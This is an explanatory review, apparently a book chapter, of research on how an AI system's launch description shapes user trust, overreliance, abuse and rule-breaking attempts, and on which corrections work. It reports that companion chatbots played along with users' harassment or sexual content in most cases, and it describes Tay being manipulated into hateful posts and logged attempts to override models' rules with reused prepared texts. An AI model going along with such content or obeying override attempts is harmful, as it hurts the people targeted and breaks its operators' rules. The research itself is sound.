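### Six models and the wrong landing pages

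*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* is the closest test of launch framing with modern language models. Robert Morabito and colleagues had 162 people in the United States each work with one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Participants first saw a product landing page that gave a model's name and release year and compared the model's scores for reasoning, speed and creativity with those of other models in the same family.

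For 54 people, the page described the model they were about to use. Another 54 were "oversold", meaning they read about a stronger model than the one they got. Someone using GPT-3.5, for example, might have read about GPT-5. The remaining 54 were "undersold" and read about a weaker model than the one they got.

Everyone rated the model before and after three tasks, each lasting at least five minutes. They used it to recreate a target picture, write a message applying for a sales job, and turn sets of initials into funny phrases. The last column of the table gives the gap between the oversold and undersold groups in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

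| Rating before use | Oversold | Accurate page | Undersold | Gap (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful and easy to use (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 | 0.43 |
| Intelligent (1 to 7) | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 | 0.66 |

Most of the gap in perceived intelligence came from people whose landing page undersold the model. They rated it 0.54 points lower than people who saw an accurate page did. Overselling raised ratings by only 0.13 points, which could easily be chance. The pattern was similar for Khadpe's travel chatbot. The landing page affected frequent chatbot users about as much as everyone else.

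According to the paper's description of the procedure, participants gave these first ratings before seeing the landing page. If so, the page could not have caused the gap. The reported order is probably a mistake in the write-up, since chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference in the intelligence ratings (p = 0.0009).

After the three tasks, ratings rose among people who had read a page that undersold their model and fell among those whose page oversold it. Ratings also fell slightly among people who had read an accurate page. For any given model, the more exaggerated the page, the further ratings fell.

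Morabito and colleagues conclude that the gap narrowed but did not close. However, they report how much each group's ratings changed, not the final ratings, and they did not test whether the remaining gap was larger than chance would produce. If ratings varied as much after use as before, a gap in perceived intelligence would have to be at least about 0.4 points to be distinguishable from chance with groups of this size, which is more than half of the original 0.67-point gap.

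The groups also used different models. A page can oversell a model only if the family has a stronger one, so 36 of the 54 people in the oversold group had the weakest model in its family and none had the strongest. In the undersold group, most had the strongest and none had the weakest. If the descriptions had stopped mattering and people could tell good models from bad, the undersold group should have given higher ratings in the end. Any lead the oversold group kept would therefore be stronger evidence of a lasting effect than its size suggests.

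The landing page also seems to have changed how people worked, at least on the task with initials. People who saw the overselling page sent more messages, wrote shorter ones and paused less between them, while those who saw the underselling page more often treated the model as a collaborator. The phrases that the oversold group submitted were also closer to the model's wording, with a similarity of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for the undersold group.

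This copying is the experiment's closest measure of reliance, but it isn't overreliance, because a joke has no right answer. Some people who were oversold on their model may also have sent so many short messages because the weaker model kept disappointing them.

The quality of the finished work depended on the model people used, and the model they had read about had no detectable effect. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated only weakly with those of human raters (about 0.3), though the raters agreed no better with one another.

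The scores people's work received did not predict changes in their opinion of the model. Opinions rose among people who felt more capable by the end and among those who said the model had exceeded their expectations. The link with expectations isn't very surprising, since both measures partly reflect whether someone was pleased.

These results come from a single session. The task with initials always came last and depended most on users' own taste, so the researchers can't tell whether the landing page's effect on behaviour grew over time or was greater on open-ended work. They didn't correct their p-values for the number of tests they ran, so the gap in perceived usefulness before use (p = 0.029) is weaker evidence than the gap in perceived intelligence, though both gaps are in the same direction.

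### How fast should an impression fade?

Anchoring is people's tendency to start from the first number they see and adjust it too little. It could explain a gap that lasts through three tasks. Good sense could also explain it, since three tasks are not much evidence and a reasonable person would still give some weight to what they had read.

Take Fay and Gus again, who expected an assistant to deserve 9 and 4 out of 10 when its work really deserved 6. Suppose each of them averages the description with their own experience:

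impression = (w × expectation + n × experience) / (w + n)

The gap between the users' impressions starts at 5 points and shrinks to 5 × w / (w + n), where n is the number of tasks on which they could judge the assistant's work. The description carries as much weight with them as w such tasks, and the table assumes that w is 10.

| Tasks completed | Gap if they can judge every task | Gap if they can judge one task in ten |
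|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.85 | 4.85 |
| 30 | 1.25 | 3.85 |
| 300 | 0.16 | 1.25 |

After three tasks, most of the gap remains even though neither of them is being unreasonable. By 300 tasks it has almost gone, provided they can tell good work from bad. If they can judge only one task in ten, the gap takes ten times as long to close, and if they can never judge the work, it doesn't close at all. (The numbers are only an illustration, and real people may give a description far more or less weight.)

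On this view, the gap that Morabito and colleagues found could fade quickly or very slowly, depending on how often users find out whether the assistant was right.

### When the mistakes come first

People also form first impressions from the first answers they see. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, studied how the order of a system's mistakes affects trust in it. They analysed ratings from 111 people who looked at 40 photographs of insects, spiders and similar creatures, each labelled with a species by a simulated AI system. Some participants saw all 19 correct labels first, and the others saw all 21 wrong ones first.

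About half the participants had at least a year of university coursework in entomology, the study of insects. Most of the others were computing students who knew little or nothing about it. Everyone rated their trust in the system after every five photographs.

The order made no detectable difference to the novices. They trusted the system throughout and overestimated its accuracy, presumably because they could not recognise most of its mistakes.

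The experts reacted very differently. Those who saw the right labels first began with high trust and lowered it as errors appeared. Those who saw the wrong labels first began with low trust, which rose only slightly when the system started getting everything right. Averaged over the session, the second group's trust was much lower than the first group's, although both saw the same 40 labels.

Of the 27 experts who saw the errors first, 11 said they strongly distrusted the system. Only eight said their trust had grown, and five said it had fallen. One expert noticed that accuracy "got much better towards the end" but found the earlier mistakes "too scandalous" to forgive.

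It is hard to say whether these experts were unfair. The system was right less than half the time over the whole session, so low trust matched its record. But if they had good reason to think the system had permanently improved, ignoring the last 19 correct labels would have been a mistake. The experiment lasted about 20 minutes and measured trust, not whether anyone acted on a label.

A launch demonstration built from hand-picked successes resembles the sequence that began with correct labels. Experts who saw that sequence corrected their impression when the errors came, but novices did not, so a flattering demonstration may do less lasting damage among people who can recognise mistakes. A visible failure at launch, like the telescope error in Google's Bard advertisement, may reduce experts' trust for longer than other people's.

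### What changes when people see the right answers

If the novices' problem was that they couldn't recognise errors, telling them the right answers should help. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments with language models. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an assistant for up to five minutes each.

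The researchers told the assistant which answer to defend, so that it was right on all, half, or none of the first four questions. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

In the first experiment, participants saw the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, which they had felt unsure about, 95 percent switched to the assistant's answer if it had been right on the first four, compared with 61 percent if it had been wrong on all four. In the second experiment, participants never saw the correct answers, and they switched about as often whether the assistant had been right (90 percent) or wrong (89 percent) on the first four.

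In the third experiment, 420 students were randomly assigned to see the correct answers or not. It was also a harder test of the assistant's influence, because the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students switched after talking with it.

| | Assistant was right on the first four | Assistant was wrong on the first four |
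|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not see them | 38% | 48% |

Everyone who switched gave up a right answer for a wrong one, so all four figures measure overreliance. Without feedback, the difference between 38 and 48 percent could easily be due to chance. With feedback, students became wary of the assistant that had misled them, but they were more easily persuaded by the other assistant's error because it had a good record.

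Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and that people lose it rather than gain it. In their fourth experiment, an assistant based on GPT-5 persuaded 83 percent of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation, while human advisers persuaded 50 percent.

The evidence that trust rarely grows is less convincing. In the third experiment, an accurate assistant misled 67 percent of people who could confirm its record, compared with 38 percent of those who couldn't. A good record also increased the assistant's success from 74 to 90 percent in one comparison in the fourth experiment, although the increase was less clear against a different baseline.

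People's stated opinions of the assistant did not always match their behavior. In the first experiment, people who had used the always-wrong assistant rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but most of them had just accepted its fifth answer. In the second, people who received no feedback sensed that this assistant made more mistakes than the accurate one, but they followed it just as often. Ayoub and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their study of automated driving.

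People without feedback also resisted some of the false answers. In the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them on the first four questions, they switched to a true answer 81 percent of the time and to a false one 48 percent of the time. But they didn't conclude from their earlier doubts that the assistant was a bad source for the fifth question.

Jones and colleagues did not vary launch framing. They told participants they would be talking to "an advisor" that might not always be correct, and that they should think critically about what it told them. The experiments show that reliance can start high despite a general warning, but not how much a different introduction would have raised or lowered it. Participants also earned nothing extra for being right, and the assistant deliberately defended wrong answers, probably more skilfully than it would defend an honest mistake.

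Even so, the results suggest why users could keep believing a launch claim. If four wrong answers in a row don't reduce reliance when nobody points them out, ordinary use may not correct an exaggerated description either.

### Why an impression can outlive its evidence

People sometimes keep an impression even after learning that it had no basis. In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and gave them scores that had nothing to do with their answers. The researchers then told them that the scores were invented. People who had received high scores still rated their own ability higher than people who had received low scores rated theirs.

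Belief perseverance is the tendency to keep a belief after the evidence for it has been discredited. The usual explanation is that people think of their own reasons for the belief, and those reasons remain when the original evidence is gone. Someone who reads that a model is brilliant at reasoning may start to notice clever touches in its answers. If they later learn that the page described another model, they will still remember those touches.

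Belief perseverance differs from the cautious averaging in the example of Fay and Gus. If Fay learned that her description was false, she should ignore it and rely only on her experience. A gap that lasted after that would be much better evidence of bias than a gap after three tasks. Morabito and colleagues told participants about the false landing pages at the end of the session, so they could have tested this by collecting ratings again afterward.

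People also affect which evidence they get. Suppose Lena has heard that an assistant writes beautifully but can't do arithmetic. She asks it for letters and speeches, which turn out well, and does her sums on a calculator. After a year she is more confident in both beliefs, although she has tested only the first.

This selective testing preserves low expectations more than high ones. If Lena had wrongly believed that the assistant was good at arithmetic, she would have kept giving it sums and might eventually have caught a mistake. Since she believes it is bad at arithmetic, she has no reason to give it any. Lee and See described the same problem with industrial automation.

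### From one session to ten days

Trust in an assistant can keep growing within a single session. In *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), 302 people had up to 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay with a language model's help. Before each prompt, they rated how much they trusted the model to support them and how confident they were that they could do the task alone. Trust generally rose during the session, while self-confidence generally fell.

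All the participants had used a language model within the previous month, so the rise didn't come only from the surprise of using one for the first time. It also doesn't show that they trusted the model too much, because the model may have actually helped them. But people writing an essay rarely find out right away that they are wrong, and those who feel less able to write it alone may also feel less able to judge the model's suggestions.

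Programming offers clearer feedback, since faulty code often fails when run. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), Shah, Porter and colleagues followed 71 computer science students at the University of California, San Diego, as they learned to use GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes and explains code. About half had never used it before.

The students first attended an 80-minute lecture. The instructor explained how language models work and demonstrated Copilot's features, deliberately showing some of its mistakes. The students then spent ten days using Copilot to add a feature to a large existing program.

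| Change in trust | After the lecture | After the ten-day project |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 49% | 39% |
| Stayed the same | 34% | 24% |
| Fell | 17% | 37% |

Of the 35 students whose trust in Copilot rose after the lecture, 17 trusted it even more after the ten-day project, but 14 lost at least some of the trust they had gained. Among all the students whose trust fell during the project, more than half mentioned incorrect code, and the same number said Copilot needed a competent programmer to do some of the work.

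A company that tracked only average trust would miss nearly all of this movement. Average agreement with the statement "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose from 2.96 out of 5 before the lecture to 3.08 after it and 3.15 after the project, and neither increase was statistically significant.

One effect of the lecture did last. Students' agreement that they understood how Copilot behaves and knew what it would do next rose from 2.59 to 3.58 during the lecture and was 3.83 after the project. An explanation of how a system works may therefore stay with people longer than enthusiasm about it, perhaps because they can use it to make sense of later mistakes. The researchers did not test whether the students could predict what Copilot would do.

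Every student attended the same lecture, so the study can't show how another introduction would have worked. It also measured only attitudes, and the students may have become more or less careful without their ratings changing. Ammari and colleagues analysed a year of ChatGPT histories, a far longer period, but they did not assign students different descriptions of ChatGPT at the start. The better evidence comparing different descriptions over several weeks is still Beggiato and Krems's driving experiment, in which visible failures wore away the trust that a flattering description had created.

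### Old impressions of better models

An impression can also last after it stops being true. In 2022 OpenAI warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers, and people who took the warning seriously had good reason to reject many of its answers. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the same caution could now be underreliance.

Suppose Milo rejects 40 of every 100 answers because they don't sound right to him. When he formed this habit, the assistant got 60 answers right and 40 wrong, and 35 of the 40 he rejected were wrong. A newer version gets 95 right and 5 wrong. If he still rejects 40, at least 35 of those must be right, even though he is no more suspicious than before.

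The landing-page experiment offers a rough test of how long a first impression lasts, because 36 participants used the strongest model in a family while believing it was a weaker one. Some used GPT-5 but thought it was GPT-3.5, like a person who hasn't noticed an upgrade. Participants who had been led to underestimate their model raised their opinion of it within the session, and the mistaken belief did not make their work worse. An outdated description may therefore do little harm to people who keep using the assistant.

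But these people had agreed to use the model for three tasks and were being paid. Someone who gave up on an assistant in 2023 can stay away and never see that it has improved.

Bad experiences may also affect trust for longer than modest descriptions do. Nourani's experts had seen the system make mistakes, and most did not say that their trust had grown when it began to get everything right. Among the 36 students in the Copilot study who had used it before, about ten mentioned incorrect code when explaining their initial trust, and only about three mentioned that language models tend to make things up. With so few people, this is only a hint that old failures may deter people from using a better model more than old warnings do.

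People who do consult an assistant don't obviously remain cautious. The GPT-5 assistant's 83 percent success rate in first conversations suggests they are not cautious enough. By contrast, in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people adopted correct advice that contradicted them only 34 percent of the time.

The form of the advice may explain some of this difference. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, some students received a one-line hint with the assistant's answer instead of a conversation. On the last question, the hint persuaded 17 percent of the students who received it, while a conversation persuaded 42 percent. People may be more willing to accept an AI's recommendation when the AI can argue for it. If so, they may underrely on improved models more often when a tool shows only a verdict, such as a diagnosis or a risk score, than when they use a chatbot.

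To measure how much underreliance old warnings cause, researchers would need to give the same current assistant to people who formed their impressions at different times and count the correct answers each group rejects. They would also need to recruit people who have stopped using assistants, because a study of active users would miss the people with the most outdated impressions.

A new version number at least gives people a reason to try an assistant again. The false landing pages relied partly on participants knowing that GPT-5 is newer and stronger than GPT-3.5. When a company improves a model without changing the product's name, someone who left after a bad answer has no such cue to return.

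## Does a playful introduction invite abuse and rule-breaking?

Trusting an assistant too much is an honest mistake, but some users insult it or try to make it break its rules on purpose. A launch that presents the assistant as a game or a cheeky character could encourage this, because users may think that provoking it is part of the fun and that nothing serious will follow if it says something awful.

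A playful introduction could also reduce abuse and rule-breaking. People may treat a character they like more kindly, and an assistant advertised as brilliant may tempt them to try to expose its mistakes.

### Tay and Xiaoice

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a teenage girl, on Twitter and several other apps. Its Twitter profile described it as "Microsoft's AI fam from the internet that's got zero chill!", meaning that it had no restraint. Tay was supposed to learn from the people it talked to. Users soon got it to write racist, sexist and Holocaust-denying tweets, some aimed at real people, and Microsoft withdrew it within 16 hours.

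Microsoft had run a similar chatbot, Xiaoice, in China since 2014 without such trouble. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a *New York Times* report that millions of young people were drawn to Xiaoice's sense of humour and listening skills, and often turned to it after a broken heart or a lost job.

Khadpe and colleagues, who ran the travel-chatbot experiments, asked 50 people how warm and competent the descriptions of these two chatbots and three others sounded. They then compared the ratings with what had happened to each chatbot.

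| Chatbot | Description | How it sounded | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | "zero chill" | Competent but very cold | Attracted trolls and closed within 16 hours |
| Xiaoice | "Sympathetic ear" | Warm | Remained popular |
| Replika | "The AI companion who cares" | Warm | Gained users, who behaved well |
| Woebot | "Tiny conversations to feel your best" | Warm | Gained users, who behaved well |
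| Mitsuku | "the world's best conversational chatbot" | Warm and exceptionally competent | Up to 30 percent of messages were antisocial |

The contrast between Tay and Xiaoice fits Khadpe and colleagues' experimental finding that people are more willing to cooperate with a chatbot they expect to be warm. But the researchers caution against concluding that the descriptions alone were responsible, and the comparison is weak even as a correlation because only Mitsuku has a figure for abuse. The others have a record of popularity or failure, and users can still insult a popular chatbot. Mitsuku also sounded warm, so the researchers attribute the abuse it received to its very competent image. With two possible explanations and only five chatbots, they could account for almost any pattern.

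No one rated how playful the descriptions were. Tay's was playful but cold, while its successor Zo's was playful and much warmer: "Always down to chat. Will make you LOL". Xiaoice was known for both humour and sympathy. If the descriptions mattered at all, Tay's coldness may have done more damage than its playfulness.

### Other explanations for Tay

China and the United States differ in far more than the slogans Microsoft used in each country. *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes the journalist Peter Bright, who suggested that Chinese censorship, and the self-restraint it produces in users, may have protected Xiaoice. Fortune (2016) also noted that local watchdogs would probably have shut down anyone who tried to have offensive conversations with Xiaoice.

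Motherboard blamed Microsoft for overlooking how much abusive language there was on Twitter. Tay's replies were also public, so anyone who provoked it had an audience. But Xiaoice had 40 million followers on Weibo, another large social network, so a public platform can't be the whole explanation.

Microsoft said that Tay had been the target of a "coordinated effort". A small organised group may need no encouragement from a profile, and its behaviour is weak evidence of how ordinary users understood the joke. Tay's design made the attack worthwhile because users could change what it said. One of its messages included the words "teach me?". The attackers would have had much less to do if Tay had kept the same profile but given fixed replies. A solemn chatbot that learned from strangers might have failed just as badly.

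All these explanations could be partly true. To find out how much the profile contributed, Microsoft would have had to release the same chatbot on the same platform under two different profiles.

### People abuse serious chatbots too

Long before Tay, *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners* (De Angeli and Brahnam, 2008) examined conversations with Jabberwacky, a chatbot that had won the 2005 Loebner Prize for human-like conversation. About 10 percent of the word stems in the conversations were abusive, and about 11 percent of the sample concerned hard-core sex. Users also tested the chatbot's cleverness and kept returning to the question of who was human and who was a machine.

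Jabberwacky existed only for conversation, so its users may have thought that anything was allowed. *How should my chatbot interact?* (2019), a survey of chatbot research, reports that people tend to test and insult chatbots more often when they can talk about whatever they like. Giving a chatbot a clear purpose might therefore discourage abuse.

Pupils aged 14 and 15 at an American school misused a computer character even though it was introduced seriously. Their online assignment presented "Joan", who appeared as a formally dressed woman, as an expert geographer who would help them choose a site for a hospital in San Francisco. Veletsianos, Scharber and Doering (2008), in *When sex, drugs, and violence enter the classroom*, found that only 38 of 745 exchanges were about the assignment. Eleven of the 25 pupils who used Joan on the first day made sexually explicit comments, as did 10 of the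 26 on the second.

These pupils had a serious task, a serious character and a teacher in charge, and many were still abusive. However, the teachers couldn't read the conversations, which probably mattered more than Joan's title. Joan also gave poor answers. When one pupil asked how to get a map overlay, she replied, "Try telling them your feelings." The study shows that an expert framing doesn't prevent abuse. It doesn't show whether a playful framing would have made the abuse worse, because there was no playful version of Joan for comparison.

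*ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) collected abuse of three other systems: a social chatbot called Alana, a version of ELIZA, and CarbonBot, which tried to sell carbon offsets to air travellers. Reviewers labelled messages as abusive 27 percent of the time for Alana, 21 percent for ELIZA and 7 percent for CarbonBot. The researchers had deliberately looked for conversations containing offensive words in the first two systems but not in the third, so the difference doesn't show that people behave better with a practical tool.

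Across the three systems, 92 percent of the abuse targeted the chatbot itself, and sexual harassment was the most common type. Alana, which had a female name and voice, received significantly more sexual harassment and sexist abuse than the other two. A company's choice of name and voice may therefore influence what kind of abuse its assistant receives, whether or not the assistant is playful.

A caring image doesn't prevent abuse either. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) found that users of companion chatbots were far more likely than the chatbots to introduce harassment, sexual content or other material that a moderation program classed as harmful. The chatbots played along in 45 to 70 percent of cases and seldom refused. Users who get that response learn that there are no consequences, whatever impression the launch gave.

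### The missing experiment

No experiment seems to have introduced the same assistant playfully to some people and seriously to others, then counted abusive messages or harmful requests. The closest studies varied something else. *Mindless Robots get Bullied* (2018), for example, measured verbal abuse of a virtual robot after priming people with ideas linked to dehumanisation (seeing others as less than human).

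*The Paradoxical Role of Humanness in Aggression Toward Conversational Agents* (Brendel, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2023) compared a humanlike chatbot with a plain one. According to *Stupid computer!*, a university summary by Donath (2024), the humanlike version had a name, a gender and a picture, and wrote in a very friendly tone with emojis. In the first experiment, with 175 people, both chatbots worked properly and the researchers saw no increase in aggression. In the second, with 201 people, both chatbots made a series of errors, and frustrated participants became aggressive, especially if they were impulsive.

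Seeing the chatbot as human made people more frustrated by the errors, but it also made them more satisfied with the service, which reduced their frustration. Those who lashed out were less likely to use highly offensive words against the humanlike chatbot. If errors are the main trigger for abuse, an oracle framing could provoke more of it than a playful one by making people angrier when the assistant fails, but nobody has tested that either.

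The right experiment would have to be large, because serious misuse is rare. Suppose 1 percent of users ask for something harmful after a serious introduction and 1.5 percent do so after a playful one. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

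where p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions. That comes to about 7,700 people per group, far more than the experiments on abuse have had.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, randomly assigned 9,586 new users of the platform Agnes AI to a warm or a neutral persona for 18 days. The warm persona increased the number of exchanges by 24 percent. The main results don't cover abuse, but they show why researchers studying it would need to report rates as well as totals. If 1 percent of exchanges were abusive under both personas, the warm one would still have 24 percent more abusive exchanges, because people talked to it more.

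### Probing is not the same as harmful use

Many people test a chatbot without any encouragement to treat it as a game. *Testing, Socializing, Exploring* (Belghith, Mahdavi Goloujeh and colleagues, 2024) describes how 24 children aged 10 to 14 used ChatGPT in nine small groups at a science museum in April 2023. The researchers told every group that ChatGPT could hold conversations "just like humans" and that they could ask it anything. Four groups mainly tested it, three mainly treated it as a companion, and two were mostly interested in what it could produce.

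The children tested ChatGPT with hard or tricky questions. One group asked for the planned date of the 1944 Normandy invasion, knowing a storm had delayed it. Another quizzed ChatGPT on the periodic table and cheered when it was right. The harshest reaction the researchers describe from these four groups came from a girl who called ChatGPT "stupid" after it left a book out of a series. The children knew adults were recording them, so they may have behaved better than they would have at home.

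Probing of this kind can help users judge how far to trust the assistant. During the museum sessions, ChatGPT multiplied 1, 2, 3, 8 and 555 and got 33,120 instead of 26,640. A child who checks that answer on a calculator learns something about when to rely on the assistant. OpenAI's feedback contest for ChatGPT invited adults to look for faults too. A playful framing that makes people curious about mistakes could therefore reduce overreliance.

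Someone who wants to defraud a pensioner or break into a computer system has that aim before the conversation starts, and a slogan is unlikely to create or remove it. There is some evidence that even verbal abuse depends heavily on the person. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* examined the tweets of 40 people who had written to one of two well-known robots. Those who had abused the robot were also more abusive in their other tweets.

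Records of real conversations suggest that attempts to break a model's rules tend to come early, while insults become more common as a conversation continues. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) analysed 777,453 English conversations with 25 models, recorded between April and August 2023 on sites where people test and compare models. The study's software flagged pressure on a model, such as attempts to override its rules, in 1.14 percent of first messages but only 0.53 percent of second messages. Hostile language, such as insults and threats, rose from 0.84 percent of first messages to 1.25 percent of twelfth messages.

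The percentages are rough because the software often flagged innocent text as hostile. It was more reliable at detecting attempts to override a model's rules, and about 82 percent of the flagged attempts in a checked sample were genuine. The 6,403 messages flagged as override attempts contained only 2,199 different texts, so people were often reusing something they had prepared or found. They had evidently decided what to do before the model replied. A launch could still have influenced that decision, but pasting in a prepared text takes more planning than joining in with a joke.

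The logs can't show why people did it. On a site for comparing models, many probably wanted to see whether a model would obey and had no use for its answer. Curiosity can still do damage, as when a prank by some of Tay's users led it to attack real people. A user who tricks an agent for fun may also harm somebody outside the conversation if the agent can send email or spend money.

### Does an all-powerful image attract harmful users?

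A launch could also attract people who already intend to misuse the assistant, without changing anyone's behaviour. OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for GPT-6 Astra could encourage criminals to try the model, even if security teams read it as a warning. Khadpe and colleagues found that ordinary people are keener to try an assistant that sounds competent, and there is no obvious reason why criminals would be different.

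The best available evidence on who a model attracts is indirect. Zeng and colleagues found that the share of conversations containing material that a moderation program classed as harassment or hate ranged from 0.54 to 7.21 percent, depending on the model. Most of the variation was already present in users' first messages, before the model had replied. The researchers conclude that models differ mainly in the users they attract, and that those with little safety training or a reputation for being "uncensored" attract more hostile and explicit requests.

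That result gives little support to the idea that a model's power attracts misuse. fastchat-t5-3b, a small open model, had the highest rate, while two of Anthropic's Claude models were among the four lowest. People who want offensive text may look for the model least likely to refuse. But most of these requests were for text such as racist jokes, which a weak model can write. Someone planning a cyberattack needs a more capable model and may choose differently. The researchers also didn't know what users had heard about each model, or which users had chosen their model themselves.

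Even a rise in serious misuse after a grand launch would be hard to interpret. The new model would usually also be more capable, and people seeking harmful help could learn about its abilities from test results or from one another. A launch that doubled the number of users would also double harmful requests if the share of harmful users stayed the same. Researchers could attribute the rise to the description only if, among people using the same model, the share of harmful users was higher for those who had seen the grand description than for those who had seen a modest one.

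## Which corrections work after people have formed an impression?

Some people will come away from a launch with the wrong idea of what the assistant can do. The company can't undo the launch, but it can add warnings, sources or pauses to the product, and schools and governments can teach people more about how such systems work. A correction works if it leads people to accept fewer wrong answers without accepting fewer right ones. A notice that made everyone reject every answer, as Dora did in the opening example, would fail.

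Many studies report only half of what the test requires, or report only what people thought of the system.

### Preparing people for a flawed assistant

*Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) tested three ways of setting people's expectations before they used an AI assistant. The assistant highlighted sentences in emails that seemed to ask for a meeting, and clicking a highlight opened a shortcut to the calendar. In earlier tests, people had expected it to be right about 75 percent of the time. The researchers set its accuracy at 50 percent so that it would disappoint users.

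The first method was an accuracy indicator, a gauge showing 50 percent. The second was a set of four example sentences with the assistant's decision on each. In one doubtful case, it had classified "Can we discuss in the morning?" as probably not a meeting request. The third was a slider that let people choose between fewer highlights, with some requests missed, and more highlights, with some false ones.

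In an experiment with 116 people, the examples made people feel they understood the assistant better, and the slider made them feel more in control. The gauge lowered expected accuracy to about 68 percent, compared with 79 percent among people who did not see it. Those who saw it had just read the true figure but still expected accuracy 18 points higher, much as Kloft's participants kept expecting help from an AI described as harmful.

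In a second experiment, 325 people handled 20 emails with one of two versions of the assistant. Both versions were right about ten emails but made different mistakes.

| | Version with more false alarms | Version with more misses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests correctly highlighted | 5 | 5 |
| Other emails correctly left alone | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 8 | 2 |
| Missed requests | 2 | 8 |
| Accuracy as users judged it | 71% | 58% |
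| Acceptance (1 to 7) | 5.65 | 5.12 |

Acceptance here means how useful people found the assistant and whether they would use or recommend it. The researchers had predicted the opposite result, because developers tend to assume that false alarms annoy users more than misses do. They suggest that the difference comes from the effort needed to recover from each error. A user can ignore a false highlight, but after a miss they have to spot the request themselves and enter the date and time. The preference could easily reverse for an agent whose false alarms lead to unwanted purchases.

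The three methods raised acceptance only for the version with more misses, from 4.56 to 5.23, although people looked at them for just 15 seconds on average. The slider had the clearest effect, but in this experiment the assistant apparently made the same mistakes wherever people set the slider, so they may simply have liked feeling in control.

None of the methods detectably changed how well people handled the emails, and Kocielnik and colleagues did not count how many of the accepted highlights were right and how many were wrong. The methods made people more satisfied with a poor assistant, which might keep them using it without making them any more careful.

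### Showing people where a system breaks

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) went further and showed some people how an AI could fail. A broadly representative sample of 418 people in the UK judged 15 predictions by a system that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Before judging them, four groups saw either no example predictions, confident ones, unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same patch of skin could change the prediction a great deal.

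This last introduction had a small and inconsistent effect. Seeing examples, rather than none, changed how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the system's performance, but only on some measures of performance. It had no reliable effect on overall trust once the researchers allowed for differences between the groups. It made no difference whether the examples were flattering or unflattering.

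People's ratings also became no better calibrated over the 15 cases. People had little chance to improve because the researchers did not tell them which predictions were right. Jones and colleagues likewise found that a chatbot's bad record did not reduce people's reliance on it unless they saw the correct answers.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the particular predictions people saw mattered far more than the introduction. The set of 15 cases a person saw explained about 31 percent of the variation in the gap between their trust and the system's real performance, and the introduction added about 3 percent. But part of the 31 percent may simply reflect differences in accuracy between the sets. If everyone gave every set a trust rating of 70, their ratings would be close to the truth for a set with 70 percent accuracy and far from it for a set with 40 percent. The set explained only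 about 6 percent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

The experiment measured ratings, not whether people would have acted on a prediction, so it can't show whether the warning would have stopped them from accepting a wrong one.

### Disclaimers and admissions of doubt

Most chatbots carry a standing disclaimer, such as a note under the text box that the assistant can make mistakes. Like a launch description, a disclaimer can make people warier in general but can't show them which answers are wrong. But the disclaimers that Metzger and colleagues tested did not affect trust. Drivers who read a true warning also tended to forget it if nothing on the road confirmed it.

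Many people also believe they already check chatbot answers. In Pyae's survey, 68 percent of frequent chatbot users said they always verified facts, and 52 percent said the same of numbers. These people would learn nothing new from a general reminder to check, even if they check less than they think.

An assistant can instead admit doubt about a particular answer. In one experiment, 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from an AI search engine that was wrong on half the questions. For one group, some of the engine's answers began with doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For another, some began with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

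| Answers shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no doubt expressed | 92% | 56% |
| First-person group, doubt expressed | 89% | 48% |
| Impersonal group, no doubt expressed | 95% | 67% |
| Impersonal group, doubt expressed | 83% | 52% |

Doubt expressed in the first person came close to reducing acceptance of wrong answers without reducing acceptance of right ones. People accepted about 8 fewer of every 100 wrong answers and about 3 fewer of every 100 right answers. When the doubt was impersonal, they accepted about 15 fewer wrong answers per 100, but also 12 fewer right ones. These comparisons were exploratory, and the expressions of doubt did not reflect the system's actual chance of being wrong. Doubt that appeared mainly on wrong answers should work better.

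People who had no AI got 74 percent of the questions right, compared with 64 percent for those whose AI never expressed doubt and 73 percent for the first-person group. The expressions of doubt therefore mostly undid the harm from a bad assistant. But people in the first-person group were less willing to use the system in future (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25), which gives a company a reason to avoid the wording that helped most.

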